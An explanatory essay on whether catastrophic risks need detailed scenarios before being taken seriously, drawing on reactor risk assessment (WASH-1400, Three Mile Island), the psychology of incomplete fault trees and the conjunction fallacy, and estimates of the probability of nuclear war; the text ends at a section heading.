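# Must a catastrophe be spelled out before it is taken seriously? Nuclear war, biological weapons and threats without detailed scenarios

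## What it means to ask for a scenario

In the study of risk, a scenario is a description of a sequence of events that leads from the present to a stated harm. Engineers write scenarios for reactor accidents, military planners for wars, and health agencies for epidemics. People disagree about how seriously to take a warning that comes without one. Some hold that nobody should worry about a catastrophe until someone can describe, step by step, how it would happen. Others reply that governments have guarded against nuclear war and pandemics for decades without knowing how either would begin, and see no reason to hold newer dangers to a stricter standard.

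A government that waits for a full description of a threat may act too late, but one that acts on every vague alarm will spend money, and sometimes restrict liberty or cause deaths, to counter dangers that do not exist.

### The two positions

Someone who asks for a scenario might argue that a danger can't be checked until someone spells out who does what and what happens next. An engineer could then judge whether the third step works, and a general could judge whether the other side would ever take it. They might add that people have been predicting the end of the world for a very long time, and most of them sounded sure. Money spent on a danger without a scenario would also be taken from the budget for one whose workings they understand.

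An opponent might answer: "You have never demanded a detailed scenario before taking nuclear war seriously. Nobody can tell you which quarrel would start it or who would misread whom, but you would still think a minister mad to close the early-warning stations for that reason. Any scenario I give you will be one of many. You will find the weak step in it and think you have ruled out the danger, when you have ruled out only one way it could happen."

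The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), calls it reasonable to demand a detailed argument for a claimed threat. His model is the case that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein made to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They explained which materials would undergo fission and why, how a runaway process would produce explosive force, how German trade policy was relevant, and what American institutions should do. Nielsen also gives reasons why people withhold such detail, one being that a worked-out path to disaster could help bring the disaster about. People now disagree in the same way about artificial intelligence. A researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic wrote that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), while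 a critic in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* wants claims that somebody could disprove.

### Possibility, probability and countermeasures

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three uses of a scenario. A scenario can show that a harm is possible, help estimate how probable it is, and guide a countermeasure by showing where somebody could break the chain of events.

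A story in which an overheated pan of oil sets fire to a kitchen proves that houses can burn, which nobody doubted. The same kind of proof can matter a great deal when the harm is unfamiliar. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and Nielsen does not attribute the mistake to a lack of imagination. Two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, do not look capable of destroying a city until one understands how a chain reaction grows. A description of the mechanism shows a listener in Leahy's position that the harm is possible.

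The story of the pan doesn't show how likely a fire is. A householder can estimate that from a base rate, which is how often events of a kind have happened in the past, used as a starting estimate. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* page lists 343,000 residential building fires in 2024. Census figures in FRED's *Total Households* (2025), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, show 132.2 million American households in 2024, or roughly 1 fire a year for every 400 households. The figure is crude, since one building may hold many households and a careful cook runs less risk than a careless one. But a householder can use it without imagining how a fire would start, and the story of the pan adds nothing to it because the count already includes kitchen fires. Where there is no count, a detailed story can't replace it. One could describe minute by minute how a magpie carries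 a lit cigarette to a thatched roof without learning whether this happens once a year or once a millennium.

Some countermeasures require a more detailed scenario than others. Working smoke alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). An alarm responds to smoke whatever started the fire, so the buyer does not have to guess the cause. The designer still had to know one part of the scenario, that smoke usually gives warning before the fire kills. Other precautions depend on knowing the likely cause. The U.S. Fire Administration attributes 46.7% of home fires to cooking, and a household that knows this has a reason to watch the stove before worrying about the wiring.

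"Cooking fires" is a scenario class, a group of scenarios that share a cause or a key step. Most professional work on risk deals with classes, even when it calls them scenarios. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. It also notes that the "scenarios" on an analyst's list are really categories. An entry such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. So a person who asks for a scenario will usually get a class, and the two sides may be arguing about how narrow the class has to be. A list of classes can also leave out some possibilities. The five leading causes of home fires account for 77% of them, and Kaplan and Garrick would enter the remaining 23% in the analysis as "other".

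British emergency planners deliberately keep the different uses of a scenario separate. For each danger on the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, the Cabinet Office writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible form of the event after highly unlikely variations have been discounted. The scenario is meant to help hospitals, councils and utilities work out what to prepare for. The Cabinet Office says it is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen, so the register is not wrong just because events unfold differently. Likelihood is scored separately. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a national power outage has a low likelihood and a catastrophic impact, and the loss of drinking water moved up to the highest impact score after further analysis of its effects on essential services.

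### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* page gives 8.9 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires in the United States in 2024, a little under 1 in 100. That figure applies only once a fire has started. To estimate a household's yearly chance of a fatal fire, one multiplies the chance of a fire by the chance of a death given a fire: 1/400 × 8.9/1,000, or about 1 in 45,000. (A single fire can kill several people, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

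A fatal fire is a conjunction, an outcome that needs several things all to happen. A conjunction is never more likely than any one of its parts, and long ones shrink fast. Take a plot with five steps, each of which has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3%.

Much scepticism about detailed disaster stories rests on this arithmetic, which is sound but easy to abuse. A sceptic who splits the same plot into ten steps and assigns 0.5 to each gets 0.1%, though the plot has not changed. For the overall probability to stay the same, each step would need a conditional probability of about 0.71. Success at one step can also make success at the next more likely. A thief who has got past the alarm has shown some skill, and is more likely than the average thief to open the safe. Multiplying the average thief's chances at every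 stage therefore gives an answer that is too low.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that added detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. In July 1982, psychologists questioned participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case of it includes a suspension, yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. People who require a detailed scenario before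 they believe in a threat may therefore overestimate its probability once they are given one.

The opposite structure is a disjunction, an outcome that any one of several routes can bring about. It is never less likely than any one of its routes. Suppose a harm has five routes, each with a 3% chance, and suppose the routes are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one does not alter the chances of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.86. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

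1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.141, or about 14%.

Each of those routes could be a five-step plot of the kind worked out above. A critic who shows that one of them cannot work has done something useful, but the total falls only from 14% to about 11%. The second speaker's complaint rests on this arithmetic, which has limits. Five routes at one chance in a million each add up to only five in a million, so "there are many ways it could happen" is a weak argument until somebody gives a reason to think that at least one of them is not negligible. The routes also may not be independent. If all five burglars rely on the same stolen key, a new lock stops them all, and the householder need not know which one was coming.

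The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* page treats both kinds of model as simplifications, since a real disaster may follow if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Stories tend to emphasise the conjunctive part. A plan that succeeds makes one good story, but people rarely tell the dozens of small, unlikely ways it could fail.

### What counts as taking a threat seriously

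A simple guide to action is the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university textbook, expresses it in money per year. PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024) puts the average American payout for fire and lightning claims at $83,991 for 2018 to 2022. At a 1 in 400 chance per year, the expected loss is about $210 a year. A precaution that costs $10 a year would pay for itself in property alone if it prevented one in twenty of those losses.

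Kaplan and Garrick thought that this single number hides too much. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance get the same value whenever their products of probability and consequence match. A household can absorb a $210 bill that is sure to come every year, but if it is uninsured and has a 1-in-400 chance each year of an $84,000 bill, it might never recover if that bill comes. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to state probability and consequence side by side, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still computes both for each failure scenario.

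An event that has never happened has no base rate. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by separating frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they took to be a measure of confidence. They compared confidence to drawing from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow is as confident of the win as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, people can assign probabilities to events that have no precedent, but those probabilities are only as good as the knowledge behind them. Someone who wants the steps spelled out first can fairly ask what that knowledge is. It may come from a scenario, past near-misses or a well-understood mechanism.

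How good the answer has to be depends on what the listener would do with it. "Taking a threat seriously" can mean studying it, spending money on it, or giving something up because of it. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. They found that it could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. A bare possibility was reason enough to spend some physicists' time on the question. Abandoning the bomb in the middle of a war, when its builders feared that Germany was making one too, would have required far stronger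 evidence, and the calculation could show whether such evidence existed.

The evidence needed to justify spending on a precaution depends partly on its cost. A smoke alarm is cheap and works against most fires, so a rough base rate is enough to justify it. Pulling down a house because it might burn would require something close to proof. The size of the possible harm also matters, because a very large loss can justify precautions even when its probability is small. The Homeland Security News Wire article warns that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. It recommends examining demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately, so that the horror of an outcome is not mistaken for evidence that it will happen.

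More is known in advance about nuclear war than about a biological attack. Nuclear weapons are familiar, few states own them, and Hiroshima showed in 1945 that a nuclear attack is possible, though nobody knows which crisis, error or decision would lead to their use. Before a biological attack, defenders may not know the agent, the attacker or what would lead to the attack, and the worst agent may not exist yet. People can therefore still dispute whether the gravest biological threats are even possible.

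## Reactor accidents that were left off the list

In the early 1970s, American engineers had to judge the danger of an accident that had never happened. About 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Engineers knew that reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and that if nothing carries the heat away, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material. But nobody knew how often the pumps, valves and people that prevent this would all fail together.

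Until then engineers had relied on lists of "design-basis accidents", credible mishaps such as a burst coolant pipe or the loss of outside electricity. A designer had to show that the plant could cope with each one. A meteor strike was possible, but regulators did not think it credible and left it out. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes an early attempt to do better. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, a government plutonium site in Washington State run by General Electric, proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each one, and combining the results. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic probabilities this way, partly because its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure.

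The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, tried again in 1972. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to use more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data to add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Some AEC officials also hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the blog of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

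### How the engineers built their estimate

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Such an assessment lists accident sequences, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them. About 60 people worked on the study over three years, at a cost of some four million dollars.

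Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken coolant pipe, and runs forward. It branches on whether the emergency cooling starts, whether the containment building holds, and so on, and each path through it is one accident sequence. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the emergency cooling not starting, and runs back to its possible causes: a stuck pump, a valve left shut after maintenance, or a loss of power. Engineers often have failure records for pumps and valves even when the whole system has never failed. They use the fault tree to work out the system's probability of failure from the records of its parts, then use that probability in the event tree.

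Some invented numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But both draw on the same power supply, which is dead 1 time in 1,000. The cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the power does:

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

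Multiplying by the chance of a broken pipe gives about 1.1 in a million per year. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply would get 1 in 10 million, 11 times too low, even though every number they used was correct. Engineers call the power cut a common-cause failure, because a single event disables parts that the analyst had counted as separate defences.

The team screened thousands of accident paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in melted fuel. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They also estimated the harm, using 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They found that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody. For 100 reactors, they put the probability of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people at 1 in a million per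 year, the same as their figure for a meteor killing that many.

### The accidents nobody had thought of

Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked one that would significantly change the total risk. One of their reasons was that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and they understood the processes that could melt it. This is a better defence than a long list, because even an accident that nobody has imagined would have to melt the fuel to cause a large release. But it doesn't show how many unlisted accidents could melt the fuel, or how often they would happen.

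Critics still worried about scenarios that the analysts, however careful, had not thought of. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased their complaint, the real list of accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and past defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the event-tree and fault-tree method sound. They could not tell whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too narrow.

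Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of one procedure used by Rasmussen's team "boggles the mind". The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures also disable the other two rods, the chance is 1 in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these models, so they took the geometric mean of the two results, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

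The reviewers agreed that a complete list was impossible even in principle. They wanted reasonable assurance that the omitted accidents added little risk, but disagreed about whether anyone could give it. Some members looked for precursors, the smaller mishaps that should occur before a major accident. If WASH-1400 had missed an important accident sequence, warning signs should have begun to appear during several hundred reactor-years of operation. The only candidate was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks. These members concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Frank von Hippel, another member, questioned whether the method could give such confidence for a machine as complex as a nuclear plant. Looking for precursors was a reasonable way to test for a missing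 accident without naming it, but it works only for accidents that give warning.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators mistakenly believed that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

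The Three Mile Island accident combined three things that WASH-1400 had already identified as important contributors to the overall risk: "transients" (upsets that require a shutdown), small coolant leaks, and human error. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The regulators already knew about this general type of accident, so a more detailed scenario might not have helped if they had given it the same low priority.

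Rasmussen's study matched the Three Mile Island accident less well in detail. His team had closely studied only two reactors, and neither came from the manufacturer of the one that failed. Risk analysts of the time also concentrated on steps that operators might forget, but these operators had deliberately turned down a working cooling system. Someone who had demanded the exact sequence of events beforehand would probably not have got it. The containment building still kept in most of the radioactivity, and its builders had not needed to foresee a stuck valve or a misread instrument.

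The accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged this consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that size, and expected health effects too small to measure. The accident is harder to reconcile with WASH-1400's estimate for melted fuel, which was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years is about 2%, rising to about 10% at the top of the estimate's range, which is five times higher. A single accident isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the industry was unlucky.

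*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the mean risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. This calls for some caution, because its publisher, the contractor Science Applications, had helped to quantify the study's fault trees and event trees. But the comparison agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the study understated the uncertainty, and found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

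### Category N+1

Kaplan and Garrick thought that the critics had found a real gap in the method and that analysts could fill it. They wrote the answers to their three questions as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The entry for "other" became category N+1, a residual category that makes the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it replaces an emotional question, "What about the things you have not thought of?", with the question of what probability the last entry should have, which evidence can address. The same entry belongs at the bottom of other lists, such as one that sorts possible nuclear wars into seven classes.

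They also rejected the critics' conclusion that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives, such as burning coal or going without the electricity, have risks of their own, and any list of those is incomplete too, so incompleteness by itself can't favour one option over another. This reply is correct, but the residual category may be larger for one option than for another. People had burned coal on a large scale for well over a century and had run commercial reactors for about two decades, so they had had more time to discover how coal does harm. To compare the options properly, somebody would have to estimate the residual for each. Lewis and colleagues recommended a step in this direction when they urged the government to assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity.

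Kaplan and Garrick proposed making the estimate with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, which distributes probability over the possible accident rates before he or she looks at the record, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the record more likely. One piece of evidence about category N+1 is always available, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. If unlisted accidents occur at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). Take a clean record of 500 reactor-years, more than twice what the industry had when WASH-1400 appeared. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of such a record would be under 1%, so the record nearly rules that rate out. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 61%, and at 1 in 20,000 it is 98%, so the record barely helps the analyst choose between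 those two rates.

Statisticians who want a prior that assumes little often choose the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate of this kind is proportional to 1/√λ. After zero events in T reactor-years, it gives a mean rate of 0.5/T:

0.5 / 500 = 0.001 per reactor-year

WASH-1400's total for every listed melt was 0.00005, so the estimate for accidents that nobody had thought of is 20 times larger. It is that high because the clean record was too short to prove unlisted accidents rare, and it doesn't show that they were that common. Bringing the mean down to 0.00005 would take 10,000 clean reactor-years, or a century for 100 reactors.

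Other priors give very different answers from the same record:

| Prior | Mean rate after 500 clean reactor-years | Rate that has a 95% chance of being higher than the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally credible | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Jeffreys | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Confident: equivalent to half an event in 10,000 reactor-years | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

The means differ by a factor of about 40. An analyst with the confident prior barely changes their estimate, because 500 reactor-years of data add little to a prior equivalent to 10,000. Their answer comes almost entirely from the prior, so a critic can fairly ask what supports it. The physics of melting fuel or several independent layers of defence might be good support. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, made a similar point about testing a chemical on 100 mice. If none of them falls ill, the experimenter can rule out a high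 rate of illness but still doesn't know how low the true rate is.

Kaplan and Garrick observed that the count for category N+1 is always zero, because an analyst who sees a new kind of accident adds it to the list. The count would therefore stay at zero however often unlisted accidents happened. A fairer record would count the accidents that were missing from the list when they happened. One such accident in 500 reactor-years would raise the Jeffreys estimate from 0.001 to 0.003. Applying Bayes' theorem to a clean record limits estimates of how often unlisted accidents happen, but it doesn't provide the third part of the triplet, the damage one would do.

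In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) still called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, and put much of the blame on analysts who stop at what the regulations require. One of Garrick's examples was the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which Unit 1 lost its means of removing heat because people had not fully understood how its valves would behave in a damaged plant. If Garrick is right, analysts could have listed some of the scenarios in the residual category with more work.

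### How people judge an incomplete list

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the analyst remembers to leave room for category N+1. Psychologists have found that people tend to leave too little.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when causes are left off a list. They showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how many failures in every 100 would have each cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that last branch. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39% of failures, so the second group should have put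 about 47% in "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the branches that were still shown. A third group, whose tree lacked the other three named branches, gave "all other problems" 23% when it should have had 61%. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that some of this shift might be reasonable. A person who finds no branch for the starting system may file a faulty starter under "battery", since either fault can stop a car from starting. The battery branch then covers more causes and should get a higher estimate. This probably explains part of the effect, but it is harder to apply to vandalism, which does not fit under any of the mechanical headings. In the same year, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found that hospitality managers similarly neglected missing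 branches when judging why a restaurant might be in trouble.

Added detail can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, the 115 forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of a question. Those asked about an invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations rated the combination more than three times as likely as the others rated the break alone. A second pair of questions asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption during 1983. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The effect was smaller, perhaps because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

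Because each forecaster saw only one version, no individual contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but they don't show which group made the mistake. Reading about the invasion may have made the second group too credulous. Or the first group may have answered too low because they couldn't think of any route to a diplomatic break. If so, the scenario reminded people of a danger they had neglected, which is what defenders of scenarios want.

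Critics of the wider research on conjunctions argue that the questions mislead people. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and some people may take "and" to mean "or". Tversky and Kahneman had already found that wording matters. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made the error. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a critic, later ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their results, published in 2001, showed that asking about numbers of people did not reliably eliminate the effect. The error is real, but its size depends on how the question is worded. People can also make the opposite error, as the sceptic did by splitting a plot into ten steps and so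 making it seem less probable. Some writers call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a common explanation for both findings in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

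P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually think of more evidence for a description when it is split into named parts, so they give it more support. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole put the probability at 58% on average. Those who judged the parts gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The real share was about 92%, so in this case the more detailed question produced the better estimate. In the car experiment, "all other problems" has no named parts and brings little to mind, so people give it too little support.

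Steven Sloman and colleagues complicated the theory in 2004 when they found that naming unusual examples of an event can lower its judged probability. People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" rated death from disease as less likely than people who read only "disease", apparently because the examples drew their attention away from more common causes of death. A list of far-fetched scenarios can therefore make a danger seem less likely than no list would.

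People usually see less risk in a possibility when it is left off a list and more when it is described vividly, although the danger is the same. Someone who refuses to believe in a threat without a scenario is likely to underestimate the unlisted ways a disaster could happen.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A list can be complete and the analysis still mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), asked what to make of an expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance. The calculation may rest on a false theory, a model that omits something important, or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the safety argument is sound, then:

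P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The expert's figure is only P(X|A), the chance of disaster given that the argument is sound. When that figure is tiny, the second term of the sum can be much larger than the first. The formula is ordinary probability theory, and Lewis and colleagues had described nearly the same sum in 1978. They said that an analyst with several models of a failure should multiply each model's answer by the chance that the model is right, then add the results. For the three control rods, giving the pessimistic model even a 1-in-10 chance of being right would have produced an estimate of 1 in 10 million, 100 times the figure in WASH-1400.

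Particle colliders provide a starker example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work on Long Island in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz argued that cosmic rays would already have made strangelets in space, and that stars which absorbed them would explode more often than astronomers observe. They put the chance of a catastrophe below about 1 in 50 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an argument of this quality has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000:

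(0.00000002 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00000102

The result is about 1 in a million, roughly 50 times the physicists' limit. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake.

The second 1 in 1,000, the value for P(X|not A), is the weak point. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, so this value has to come from whatever else is known about the hazard. A physicist who has separate grounds for thinking strangelets almost impossible might put it at 1 in a billion, and the total would then stay close to 1 in 50 million. Without such evidence, anyone could use the formula to make any activity look alarming by choosing a large enough value for P(X|not A).

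The formula also shows the value of a second argument. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might make black holes, physicists replied that theory predicts such holes would evaporate at once. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added that if the holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made some that destroyed certain dense stars. Astronomers can still see those stars. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the two rest on different assumptions, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. If they share an assumption, one error could undermine both, just as one power failure can stop two pumps on the same supply.

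## Estimating the chance of nuclear war

Rasmussen's engineers used failure records for pumps and valves to estimate how often a reactor would melt down. Nobody has such records for a war between nuclear powers. Analysts have instead counted near misses, listed the routes to war, asked experts for an overall probability, and asked them how a particular crisis would unfold. These methods need very different amounts of scenario detail. An expert can put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% without describing a scenario, while a forecast of a particular crisis begins with a page of hypothetical events.

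A simple base rate would need no scenario either, but *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why it fails. There had been one nuclear war in 72 years, which gives a rate of 1 in 72 per year. But the United States invented the bomb during that war and used it when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The danger also rises and falls with international tension, so an average over the past may be wrong for next year. The record is also biased, because a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to calculate the rate.

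### Counting near misses

Some analysts count the occasions on which a nuclear war nearly started. The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, assumed one such crisis every 69 years, the time since 1945, and a one-in-three chance that it would end in nuclear war:

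1/69 × 1/3 = 1/207, or about 1 in 200 per year

At that rate, a child born today would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. The estimate requires only one class of scenario, "crises like Cuba", and no knowledge of what would cause the next one. But it assumes that such crises will continue at the same rate, that the next will be as dangerous as the last, and that the 1962 crisis had a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war.

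The estimated rate of crises comes from a single event. With one crisis in 69 years, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from once in 12 years to once in 2,700 years. If we keep the assumption of a one-in-three chance that a crisis leads to war, the yearly risk of war could be as high as 1 in 37 or as low as 1 in 8,000.

The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how close it came to war. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, collected their estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of one. With Bundy's figure, Sandberg's calculation gives 1 in 6,900 per year instead of 1 in 207. Kennedy was also estimating the chance of war, which might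 have stayed conventional.

But none of these men knew everything that could have gone wrong. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, which came out only in 1992. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman suggests a roughly 25% chance that the crew would have fired, since one of the two officers wanted to. However, two men are a very small sample, and Baum and colleagues note that, according to other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing.

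Arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig considers it meaningless to turn the frequency of near misses into a probability, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*. Baum replied that the objection applies to methods that treat past incidents as repeated trials. An analyst can instead treat the probability as a degree of confidence, as Kaplan and Garrick did. That makes the probability meaningful, but the analyst still has to judge how dangerous each incident was, which historians and strategists have not settled. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

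The incidents are consistent with both views. Baum and colleagues compiled 60, including the Second World War, and the other 59 ended without a nuclear attack. If each of the 59 had carried a separate 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one every time would have been only about 5%, so the average risk was probably lower. If each had carried a 1% chance, avoiding nuclear war every time would have been slightly more likely than not. But 59 incidents at 1% each over 72 years amount to a yearly risk of about 0.8%, which is higher than Sandberg's estimate. Someone who thinks each incident was 99% safe may therefore still have to accept a substantial risk of war.

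Hellman estimates the chance at about 1% per year, with a range of a third of a percent to 3%. He argues that 10% is too high, because at that rate the world would have had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving the 66 years from 1955 to 2021. His argument against 0.1% is weaker. At that rate the world could expect to last about 1,000 years, and one major crisis every 66 years would mean 15 crises. Hellman thinks it likely that at least one of them would end in nuclear war. This is almost certain with Kennedy's lower odds of one in three, but the chance is only 14% with Bundy's 1 in 100, and 0.1% per year then no longer looks too low. The 66 years without a nuclear war don't settle the matter either, since such a period would be quite likely at 0.1% per year (94%) and slightly more likely than not at 1% (52%).

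The estimate can also change quickly with the news. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. If the gun has six chambers, the yearly risk rose from about 1% to about 17%.

### Listing the routes to war

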